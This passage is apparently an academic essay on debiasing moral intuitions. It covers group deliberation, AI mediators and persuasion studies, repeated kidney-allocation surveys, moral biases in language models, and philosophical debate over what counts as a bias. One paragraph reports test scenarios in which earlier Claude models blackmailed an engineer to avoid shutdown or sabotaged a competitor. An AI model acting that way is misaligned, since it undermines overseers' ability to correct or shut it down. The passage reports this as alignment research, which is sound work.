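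Groups can do much better than individuals on problems with a demonstrable answer. In one such problem, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% to 20% of people get such a problem right alone. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% got it right after discussing it in small groups.

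Critics of the theory object that if people argue in order to win, they should use a discussion to defend themselves more skillfully, not to change their minds. Mercier and Sperber can answer that listeners benefit from accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones. That answer works well for the cards, where a person who sees why 7 matters can prove it to the others, but nobody can prove in the same way that five more years on a waiting list outweigh a twenty-year difference in age. In a later review, Mercier favors judging everyday arguments by how much they should change a listener's confidence rather than by their logical validity. This suits moral arguments better, but people who weigh the reasons differently will also disagree about how much their confidence should change.

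How much discussion helps should also depend on who takes part. Mercier and Landemore expect groups to outperform individuals when members disagree at the start. If everyone shares the same view, they will give one another more reasons for it and few objections.

### What happens to moral opinions in groups

An exercise in Colorado illustrates how much a group's composition may matter. In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about sixty citizens in ten small groups, each from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

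In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 voters from across the country for a long weekend called America in One Room. The participants read balanced briefing material, talked in moderated groups of mixed opinion and questioned experts. They answered the same questions before and after the event. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for some expensive programs also dropped sharply. A control group that did not attend changed much less.

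These are changes in policy opinions, which depend on facts as well as values. Participants had also received information, heard experts answer questions and spent a friendly weekend with strangers, so we can't tell from the results how much the discussion itself contributed. Still, both parties moved away from their more extreme proposals, which is hard to explain by a slanted briefing. The two exercises differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of diversity, but the contrast between them is what Mercier and Landemore would predict.

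Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami studied something closer to moral intuition in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022). Participants judged dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five that had to agree on an answer, and then alone again. The groups approved of breaking a moral rule for the greater good more often than their members had alone. In the second round of individual judgments, members were again less willing to approve than the group had been.

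If the group had discovered a good argument, its members should have kept the new verdict. The researchers suggest instead that being in a group made it less stressful to endorse breaking a rule, and in a second experiment, anxiety fell during the discussion. People may also have given in to reach an agreement. Researchers studying how discussion changes people's views should record private answers afterward, since the group's verdict may overstate the change.

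### AI systems as mediators and discussion partners

Moderated discussion is expensive, and AI systems could offer it to far more people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built by researchers at Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system presented the likely favorite. The system then revised the statement in response to members' criticisms. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to converge.

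Convergence is useful to a group that has to act together, but it is weaker evidence of better judgment, because the system selects statements for their predicted popularity. Five people who share a prejudice could all like a statement that expresses it.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Participants judged how good the advice seemed, and a fluent, considerate answer can seem good even if its conclusion is wrong.

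A model may even add framing effects of its own. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, compared how several models and hundreds of people responded to moral dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. The newest systems of late 2026 are far more capable and may do better. Researchers who use a model as a discussion partner would still need to test it for the errors it is supposed to correct in people.

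The larger worry is that such a partner can easily change people's minds. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave 767 Americans a trolley problem with advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

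Later AI systems are much more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It found that the methods that most increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate. An AI discussion partner trained to change people's minds could therefore be worse at informing them.

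This kind of influence can be strong even when it is open. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot quietly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved it by 21. The order effects that Demaree-Cotton collected averaged about 20 points, though the topics and measures were different. An experimenter who removed an order effect by adding a persuasive conversation could easily introduce a new influence of the same size.

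Persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers in conspiracy theories discussed their theory with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This counts as an improvement because there is independent evidence about the events in question, such as who planned the September 11 attacks. Moral discussions lack that kind of check, so researchers have to look for other signs of improvement.

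### How a study could tell improvement from persuasion

The simplest check is to reverse the side that the AI system takes. Krügel and colleagues did this, and because advice in either direction moved people, it can't have been bringing them all closer to the right answer. A fuller experiment would vary the wording of the question as well. Suppose that 60% of people approve of a transplant policy when they read how many patients it saves, and 40% when they read how many die. Researchers assign people at random to one wording and to an AI partner that argues for or against the policy, and record private answers afterward. Two invented sets of results show what they might find:

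| First wording | AI argues | Approval if the AI only persuades | Approval if people become steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | For | 80% | 53% |
| "Die" | For | 60% | 51% |
| "Saved" | Against | 40% | 50% |
| "Die" | Against | 20% | 48% |

In the first set, the wording still makes a difference of 20 points, and the AI's side adds a difference of 40. In the second set, the wording makes a difference of only two points and the AI's side a difference of three. Without the reversal, an AI that pushed nearly everyone to approve could mislead researchers. If approval rose to 97% with one wording and 95% with the other, the framing effect would have almost vanished, but only because almost everybody had adopted the AI's opinion.

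People who hear only the arguments for a policy may reasonably judge it differently from people who hear only the arguments against it. Researchers could rule out this explanation by giving everyone both sets of arguments and varying only which side the AI appears to favor. The AI's apparent preference should have little influence on someone who is judging the arguments for herself.

They could also borrow Paxton's idea of using both strong and weak arguments, and have people on both sides of the question rate the arguments in advance. A partner that helps people think should make them less receptive to the weak arguments, including those for the conclusion they like, whereas one that only persuades could make both weak and strong arguments more effective. A comparison group that read the same facts and arguments alone, for the same length of time, would show whether the conversation had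 contributed anything.

The most useful test may be whether any benefit carries over to cases the AI never mentioned. After a conversation about kidneys, participants could judge a new problem about ventilators, with the order and wording varied at random. If they have learned to notice what a description leaves out, those variations should affect them less. Testing them again some weeks later, without the AI, would show whether they had kept that skill or only the opinion they formed during the conversation.

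Researchers should also tell participants afterward how the AI tried to influence them and let them revise their answers. Someone who changed her mind because the AI reminded her of the patients who would die can reconsider that reason and stand by it, while someone who changed hers because the AI flattered her may want to return to her original answer. These decisions aren't conclusive, because many of Krügel's participants failed to notice that the advice had affected them. They can supplement the randomized comparisons but not replace them.

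## Repeating the questions and building a model from the answers

A survey that asks each moral question once cannot show whether people would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 of these choices. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

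The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, which described the patients in more detail. On easy pairs, nearly everyone agreed, and people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the second study's three hard pairs, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. In one hard pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three and supported nobody. The first patient received 53% of the choices. The paper's abstract gives instability on controversial cases as around 10–18%, although the four such cases in its results range from 10% to 14%.

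These figures measure how often a person's answers differ from their most common one. Two answers from the same person will differ from each other more often. If each answer independently departs from the usual one 15% of the time, two answers will differ 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of the time. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with those from studies that ask only twice. Boerstler and colleagues cite one such study, by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched sides on whether to sacrifice one person to save others. If everyone were equally unsteady, those rates would mean that people departed from their usual answer only 4% to 11% of the time. The comparison is rough because those participants could also choose a neutral midpoint, but hard kidney choices seem no more stable than answers to these dilemmas.

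Carelessness does not explain much of the instability. In the second study, people saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above). The best predictor of instability was how close the choice was. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate a score for how highly that person ranked each patient, and people changed their answers more when the two patients' scores were similar (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and stability).

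This fits Jennifer Wright's finding that people's confident judgments shift less with the order of the cases. Her finding gives Cecchini and colleagues a reason to collect only confident judgments, but doing so tends to exclude difficult choices, which Boerstler and colleagues point out reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Almost everyone will favor a patient who both drinks less and has more years to gain, so that answer can't show how many years should outweigh how many drinks.

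### How far repetition helps

Suppose a person has a settled view, and each of her answers departs from it 15% of the time, independently of the others. If researchers ask three times and take the majority answer, they get her view wrong only if at least two answers depart from it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6%. With five answers, the probability of error falls to about 3%.

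The calculation is less encouraging if people differ in how consistently they choose, as they did in Boerstler's study. On the hard pairs, some people always chose the same patient and others split their choices evenly. The table compares the first example with a group in which half the people always follow their view and half depart from it 30% of the time. The last column shows one person who favors patient B but chooses patient A 70% of the time because of a wording used in every session.

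| Answers per person | Wrong if everyone departs 15% of the time | Wrong if half depart 30% of the time and half never | Wrong if the wording misleads her 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 6% | 11% | 78% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 8% | 84% |

In the last column, repetition makes the result worse. The bias is present every time, so taking the majority answer removes the occasions when she happened to resist it. Researchers who saw her choose A in four sessions out of five might conclude that she held a firm conviction. They could discover the problem by changing the wording between sessions and checking whether her answers change with it.

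The answers also have to be independent. Someone who is tired or remembers her last choice may give the same unusual answer twice in one sitting, so three answers on different days are more informative than three on one afternoon. And the calculation assumes that she has a settled view. If she is evenly divided, five answers will still produce a majority, but an arbitrary one. Recording that she is undecided, as the option to flip a coin does, would be more accurate. Such people are hard to identify from a few answers. Someone who chose at random every time would still appear 62% stable over ten answers, on average, because one patient usually gets more of the choices by luck.

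Random departures distort a group's totals less. If 60% of people favor patient A and everyone departs from their view 15% of the time, A still wins with 57% of the choices. Boerstler and colleagues argue that instability makes it hard to be certain of a majority as narrow as 53%. That is true, but with only 52 participants, the choice of participants probably creates more doubt, since another 52 could easily have leaned the other way. A kidney exchange that follows a group's ranking may therefore do better to recruit more people than to question the same ones repeatedly.

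### Telling a change of mind from noise

People may also change their answers because they have reconsidered. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such changes from noise. They described kidney patients by eight facts and again asked for 60 choices a session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Their results cover 404 people, about a third of those who passed the attention checks. The rest completed fewer than three sessions, so the sample probably overrepresents conscientious participants. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients.

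The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They used the models to predict choices between thousands of random pairs of patients, and measured how often two models of the same person agreed, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12, misreported as positive in the text). This is evidence of gradual change, because if people were only answering noisily around a fixed view, sessions a day apart should agree no better than sessions ten days apart. But the gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

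Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed only about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of different people. But 60 answers are not many to fit a model to. When the researchers simulated participants who followed one rule without error, the models of these participants agreed only about 88% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person may therefore come from the fitting. Boerstler and colleagues take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide. It could equally come from noise, because a person with a fixed view who sometimes departs from it would also produce models that disagree. A better comparison would use simulated participants who follow one rule but depart from it at random as often as real people do.

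Keswani and colleagues also found that people who usually repeated their answers tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. People whose answers were less steady kept using many facts. Some of this less steady group seemed to use the facts in much the same way each time, while others weighed them quite differently from one session to the next.

Each pattern has an innocent and a worrying explanation. People who come to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they care about, or they may be tired and looking for a shortcut. People whose weights keep moving may be reconsidering each case on its merits or answering carelessly. The evidence for large shifts in weights is also weaker than it looks, because the measure adds up all changes so far and so can only rise from one session to the next, even if the changes are random.

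Predicting people's later choices gives better evidence of real change. In three of four tests, predictions for people whose answers and fitted models were both unsteady got worse the further a session was from the one that supplied the training data. Noise alone would make predictions equally poor at any distance. Models trained on these people's own choices also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the steadiest group.

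Another way to tell the difference is to check whether changes last. Someone who changes her answer for a good reason should usually keep the new one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants judged the same dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and those who had changed once were more likely to change again. Fewer than a fifth of the changed verdicts came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. So most changes in moral judgment over a few weeks probably do not come from reflection.

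How a developer should use the answers depends on why they changed. If the changes are noise, it makes sense to combine all of a person's answers. If she was learning what she thinks, the latest answers deserve more weight, and if she was getting tired, the earliest do. These policies could produce different models from the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why answers changed, and that researchers need to collect reasons as well. One simple method would be to show a participant her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by and why.

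### What simple fitted models miss

Many of the models in this research give each fact about a patient a weight and add up the results. The chance of choosing patient A over patient B then follows from the difference between their totals:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = *w*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *w*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + …

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while patient B would gain 10 years and has one child. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model predicts that she will choose A 62% of the time.

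On this model, a person whose values never change will still choose B in 38% of sessions. The model therefore predicts some instability when a choice is close. But a program that always gives the kidney to the patient with the higher total would choose A every time, turning a slight preference into a strict rule.

The model also assumes that every additional child, year or drink counts the same, regardless of the patient's other characteristics. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys and found that many did not think this way. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise adjusted how a fact counted. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. Another thought time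 on the waiting list became important at around five years, when the danger to health grows. Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was, so the importance of one fact depended on another.

A simple model can mispredict a person's choices even if her answers are perfectly consistent. For example, someone might give a patient four points for having any children, nothing extra for a second child, and one point for each year of life gained. The best straight line through her values for no children, one child and two children rises by two points per child. If she compares a patient with two children who would gain 10 years and a patient with one child who would gain 11, she prefers the second by a point. A model that uses the fitted line scores the first patient a point higher, because it adds two points for the second child, while she adds none.

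Four of the 20 participants also revised an opinion while explaining it in the interviews. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of these wanted more information. When the researchers offered five descriptions of how people decide, many participants said that adding up weighted factors best matched their own thinking, but they could say only which factors weighed more, not by how much.

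Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each of these habits is. People's explanations may also differ from their real reasons, and having to explain a choice probably makes them more methodical. Still, the interviews reveal specific mistakes that a weighted total will make, and researchers could look for these mistakes in a larger set of choices.

More flexible models can handle thresholds and combinations. In Boerstler's second study, one such method predicted participants' choices with 89% accuracy. There may be little room to improve, since the participants gave their usual answer to the repeated pairs only 93% of the time. But such models are hard to inspect. A hospital could know that the model usually agrees with its surgeon but not whether the model reflects his judgment about need or his dislike of heavy drinkers.

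### Biases in language models

Researchers sometimes use language models to stand in for survey participants, and many people ask these models for moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, an earlier version of the paper that reported the models' preference for inaction. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When breaking a moral rule would do more good, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and a second study with 490 people found the same. People did not lean toward "no" as the models did, so the models could not simply have copied this tendency from typical human answers to these questions.

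In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the preference for inaction on a wider range of cases. In one of them, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend knows how to end its suffering humanely. In one version the friend waits for your instruction ("Will you have your friend do it?"), and in the other he will go ahead unless you stop him ("Will you stop him?"). Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second.

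Eight models answered "no" to both versions in between 6% and 55% of 218 such pairs. The average was about 30%, higher than the 17% for a random sample of all the pairs the researchers had written, because the researchers kept the pairs on which five simulated moral philosophers disagreed. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time, so it was not especially consistent. All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026.

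Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions meant to reduce the bias. Asking a model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again made the bias worse on average, although a similar instruction has helped people evaluate evidence more fairly. Asking it to state a moral principle first reduced the bias but made it answer "yes" to both more often. Techniques that correct human judgment may therefore fail on a model, and a test that counts only one kind of inconsistency can miss the other.

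The answer format affects models' moral judgments too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models changed their verdicts when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". It concluded that earlier claims about how closely models match human moral judgment could not be upheld.

Newer models still have this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different amounts of reasoning, in 1.35 million trials. A model that approves of an act should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" and "no" to "do you oppose?". When it doesn't, it may favor the word "no", the option printed last, or one kind of verdict. Huang varied these separately and measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Every setup showed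 at least one bias. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a total bias of 0.91 toward answering "no", nearly all of it due to the word and its position. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, however that verdict was labeled.

More reasoning reduced some of these biases and left others in place. Letting the models answer in their own words worked better. Two other models sorted the answers by recommended course of action, and their classifications matched 99.3% of the time. The results also closely matched ratings that the tested models had given on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). Free text gives researchers a better record of a model's moral views, although it doesn't make those views correct.

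A model that agrees with people on a set of cases may still disagree with them when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added information to moral dilemmas and measured how much it increased willingness to break a rule. Most of the shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to a statement of the act's good consequences. The 132 people in a comparison survey responded least to such a statement (8 points) and most when the person in need was a relative or friend (12 points). How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its judgments would shift as theirs did.

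### Whether verdicts on cases are enough

Even if researchers had thousands of stable verdicts, free of every known bias, an AI system would still have to apply them to cases that nobody had judged, and the same verdicts can support different principles. Most people would give a kidney to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old. They might think the kidney should go where it will add the most years of life, or that the older patient has already had a fair share of life. The two principles agree about this pair, but they disagree if the 30-year-old will die of another illness within five years even with the transplant, and the older patient is 60 and could live another 20.

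Language models show a similar ambiguity. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a written statement of how the models should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values if the earlier documents had described different ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that adding more examples of the same kind can also be an inefficient way to teach a model. Their test used fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. When they trained a model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well, its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons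 for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on cases so close to the test also failed to reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, though it improved the test score. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These were much less like the test, yet they achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

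These results bear on human moral judgments only by analogy. A language model wrote the training examples, and the aim was to make a model act on values Anthropic had already chosen, not to discover which values it should have. No one compared a collection of human verdicts with a collection of human reasons, and verdicts about kidneys might carry over to new cases better than examples of an AI declining to blackmail someone. Still, the experiments give developers reason to doubt that a long list of verdicts, even correct ones, would be enough, and they support Cecchini and colleagues' plan to look for the reasons behind intuitions.

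However, asking people for their reasons can't fully replace asking them to judge cases. People in the kidney interviews could rank the factors that mattered to them but could not give exact weights, which researchers can estimate only from choices. People may also adopt a principle to fit a verdict that was influenced by the order of the cases, as some philosophers seem to have done with the doctrine of double effect. A sensible procedure would have participants judge some cases, state the principle they think they are following, and then judge new cases where the principle clearly implies a verdict. If the two don't match, participants could revise their verdicts or the principle. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on principles and examples together seemed to work best.

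### Public consultations by AI developers

No AI developer appears to have used debiasing in a public consultation in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's exercise with about 1,000 people came closest to the procedure above because participants gave reasons for their rankings, but the rankings recorded what they preferred, not what they thought was morally right. Anthropic's much larger survey collected wishes rather than moral judgments.

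A developer could check for both noise and bias at little cost by inviting 200 of 1,000 participants back two weeks later, then giving half of them the same questions and the other half reworded versions. Suppose 25% of answers change in the first group and 40% in the second. The first figure would measure ordinary instability, which more answers would average out. The extra 15 points would come mainly from the wording, so the developer would have to rewrite those questions or treat the answers to them with more caution.

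## Who decides what counts as a bias

A developer who rewrites a question because its wording changed people's answers has made a moral judgment that the wording should make no difference. Few people would object to that judgment, but researchers make the same kind of judgment whenever they call something a bias, and many people think some of the factors they call biases do matter. Cecchini and colleagues expect critics to say that their method is therefore circular, or that it manipulates participants' opinions. According to this objection, researchers build their own moral views into the list of biases, then get those views back as the public's improved intuitions.

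More experiments cannot remove the problem. Rini points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Morality and Cognitive Science* that science can show which factors influence a moral judgment but not which of those influences are distortions. Kneer and Skoczeń could measure how much more people blamed the strawberry farmer when the flood killed three people, but they had to ask people separately whether the deaths should have made a difference.

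### Rini's regress argument

Rini developed this point into an argument against debunking, which means discrediting a moral judgment by showing that it comes from an unreliable psychological process. One of her examples is Loop, a trolley case in which the side track curves back to the main line. If the one person were not standing on it, the trolley would come around and kill the five anyway. Liao and colleagues found in 2012 that people's verdicts on Loop depended on which trolley case, if any, they had judged just before. Suppose a researcher concludes that nobody should rely on these verdicts. As Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, reconstructs it, Rini's reply goes roughly like this:

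1. The researcher assumes that a way of judging does not track the moral truth if its verdicts vary with the order of the cases and the variation is not due to learning.
2. That assumption rests on other moral judgments, such as our refusal to accept that an act is wrong when we read about it first and permissible when we read about it second.
3. Those judgments have psychological causes too. If they resemble the verdicts on Loop, the researcher has reason to doubt them and ought to check them.
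4. To check them, she has to decide which psychological causes are trustworthy, and for that she needs further moral judgments.
5. She then has to check these as well, and so on without end, so she never establishes that the verdicts on Loop are unreliable.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed a similar regress in arguments against morality as a whole, but he thought psychology might still discredit particular judgments. Rini thinks this more modest project fails for the same reason.

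Yeo's best reply concerns the second step, and it uses one of Rini's own comparisons. Testing whether a cat can recognize spiders seems to require that you can recognize them yourself. But suppose someone puts a spider in one box and a ball of dust in another, without telling you which is which. If the cat pounces on each box half the time, you can tell that it is bad at recognizing spiders, as long as you know that the contents never switch places. Similarly, a researcher can tell that verdicts that change with the order of the cases are unreliable without knowing which verdict is right, as long as the right answer doesn't change with the order. Yeo thinks we know that it doesn't from our concept of morality, not from surveying particular cases. When people's judgments vary with the order, nobody treats this as evidence that the moral truth varies too.

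Yeo also doubts the third step. The researcher could support her assumption with judgments about keeping promises, which have little in common with Loop, or with judgments about pushing the man off the footbridge, which hardly changed with order in Wiegmann's experiment. Even if the doubt does spread, it may only weaken her case. Suppose new evidence adds 10 points of support for her assumption, and each of those points lowers her trust in the verdicts on Loop by half a point, for a loss of 5 points. Suppose also that each point lost there lowers her trust in the judgments behind her assumption by 0.7 of a point, for a loss of 3.5 points. If she subtracts that full loss from the assumption's support, it still has a net gain of 6.5 points.

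These replies work well for order and wording, but the comparison with the boxes is less helpful for other factors. Suppose people condemn a doctor for killing a patient but not for letting one die. If killing is worse than letting die, the right answer differs between the two cases, as if someone had switched the contents of the boxes. A researcher therefore can't call the difference a bias without first taking a position on whether killing is worse.

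### Norms that researchers could assume

Cecchini and colleagues partly accept the charge of circularity. They think some starting assumptions are inevitable. In their view, respect for human dignity justifies removing social prejudice, and the standards of rationality that scientists already follow justify removing cognitive errors. Researchers can hardly be completely neutral anyway, because they have to choose which facts to include in a question. Cecchini and colleagues therefore prefer norms that liberal democracies and scientists have long accepted to arbitrary ones that go unnoticed. They also concede that what counts as a bias is debatable "to some extent".

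This is a good answer to someone who objects to making any assumptions, but it is less useful when two people accept these norms and disagree about a particular bias. Rini told Marshall, in *Moral Disturbances*, that science can pick out good moral reasoning if people already agree on what makes reasoning good, but is largely irrelevant if they don't. For example, a brain scan could show that emotion influenced someone's moral decisions. If she wants to keep emotion out of them, she learns that she has failed, but if she thinks that emotions often help people judge well, the scan gives her no reason to change.

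How much the assumed norms help therefore depends on the bias. The least contested biases are those caused by the order of the cases and the wording of the facts. Even with order, a person may learn something from the first case that she should use in the second. Demaree-Cotton once treated a judgment as unreliable if changing an irrelevant factor would have reversed it, but she has since rejected that test. In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, she argues that we can learn very little from such dependence about the process that produced the judgment. For example, a juror might notice a crucial detail in a photograph only because of where she happened to sit. Her verdict would then rest on good evidence even though it depended on her seat.

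Whether the influence of luck counts as a bias is more disputed. A researcher who removed its effect from judgments of Kneer and Skoczeń's farmer would be applying most people's own standard for blame but overruling about half of them on punishment.

People may also judge an act differently depending on whether the agent is "you" or "John". Rini's encyclopedia article treats this as inconsistent, since moral requirements apply equally to people in the same situation. Almost everyone accepts that principle, but there is disagreement over whether the two situations are the same, because readers know themselves better than they know John, as Demaree-Cotton noted. A researcher could reduce this problem by describing both agents more fully.

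Whether acting is morally different from failing to act is much more contested. Cheung and colleagues counted a preference for inaction among the "cognitive biases" of language models. But many philosophers, and presumably most people who refuse to push the man, think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Neither science nor liberal democracy settles the matter, because someone can respect human dignity and reason carefully on either side.

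Partiality may be the hardest case because the word covers such different attitudes. A liberal democracy can hardly allow a preference for one's own race to shape public policy, but most people would think badly of a father who felt no special duty to his own child. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer says that even the intuition behind that duty may be a biologically programmed bias. Partiality is a particular difficulty for Cecchini and colleagues, who want to remove social prejudice but value moral intuitions partly because people across many cultures regard helping one's own group as good. A preference for one's own group can be an example of either the prejudice or the widely shared value.

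### How the list changes the values

An invented example shows how much can depend on these choices. The brakes of a self-driving car fail. If it goes straight on, it will kill two pedestrians. It could also swerve into a cyclist, or into a wall, which would kill its only passenger. A participant says that it should go straight on. She thinks that steering into someone is far worse than failing to avoid someone, and because she imagines her son in the car, she also gives the passenger's life extra weight. Four teams of researchers, each with a different list of biases, could draw these conclusions from her answers:

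| What the team counts as a bias | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Order and wording only | Go straight on and hit the two pedestrians |
| Order, wording and partiality | Go straight on, because steering into the wall also means killing someone |
| Order, wording and the difference between acts and omissions | Swerve into the cyclist |
| All four | Swerve, with nothing to choose between the cyclist and the passenger |

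All four teams have the same data, and none has made a statistical mistake. Better experiments would help them measure more exactly how strongly she holds each view, but would not help them decide which views to ignore.

Age raises the same problem with real data. Cecchini and colleagues mention that the code of ethics of the IEEE, an engineers' association, forbids age discrimination, while participants in studies of self-driving cars tend to favor saving the young. In Freedman's first kidney survey, age was among the facts people most often said should count. If the researchers had regarded this as prejudice, they could have left age out, as they did race, and their model could not have favored a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old with the same habits and health.

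Deciding what to leave out of a survey is a moral choice. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about which people a self-driving car should spare. Its designers left out race and ethnicity. Kim and colleagues call the result bad anthropology because it hides prejudices that people have. They also think it is ethically unsound because nobody evaluated the preferences that remained. The designers were surely right that race should not affect whom a car spares, but they could not have learned this from people's answers.

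### Discounting whole classes of intuition

The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, who is also a psychologist, would discount the whole class of intuitions behind deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. The intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge is a typical example. They would keep the intuitions behind consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Greene's brain-imaging studies suggested that emotional processes drive deontological judgments and that more deliberate reasoning drives consequentialist ones.

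Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, first rejects some tempting but bad versions of the argument against deontological intuitions. We can't dismiss an intuition just because it is emotional, since emotions may be a way of noticing what matters. Nor can we dismiss it just because it evolved, since the inclination to save more lives presumably evolved too. The better version is that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, namely whether the harm is "up close and personal". Humans have always been able to kill by hitting and pushing, but have been able to kill by throwing a switch for only a couple of centuries, and Singer sees no moral importance in that difference.

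Berker has four worries about this argument:

1. Nobody has shown that closeness is what people respond to. Greene has admitted that his original way of separating personal from impersonal harm doesn't work. In a later study by Greene and colleagues, people who doubted that the push would save the five were also more likely to condemn it, which suggests another explanation.
2. Once researchers identify the real factor, it may seem relevant after all. Whether someone kills at close range looks unimportant, but whether he starts a new threat to another person's life does not.
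3. The other side can make the same complaint. Deontologists think that consequentialist intuitions ignore something important by adding up benefits and harms as if they all fell on one person.
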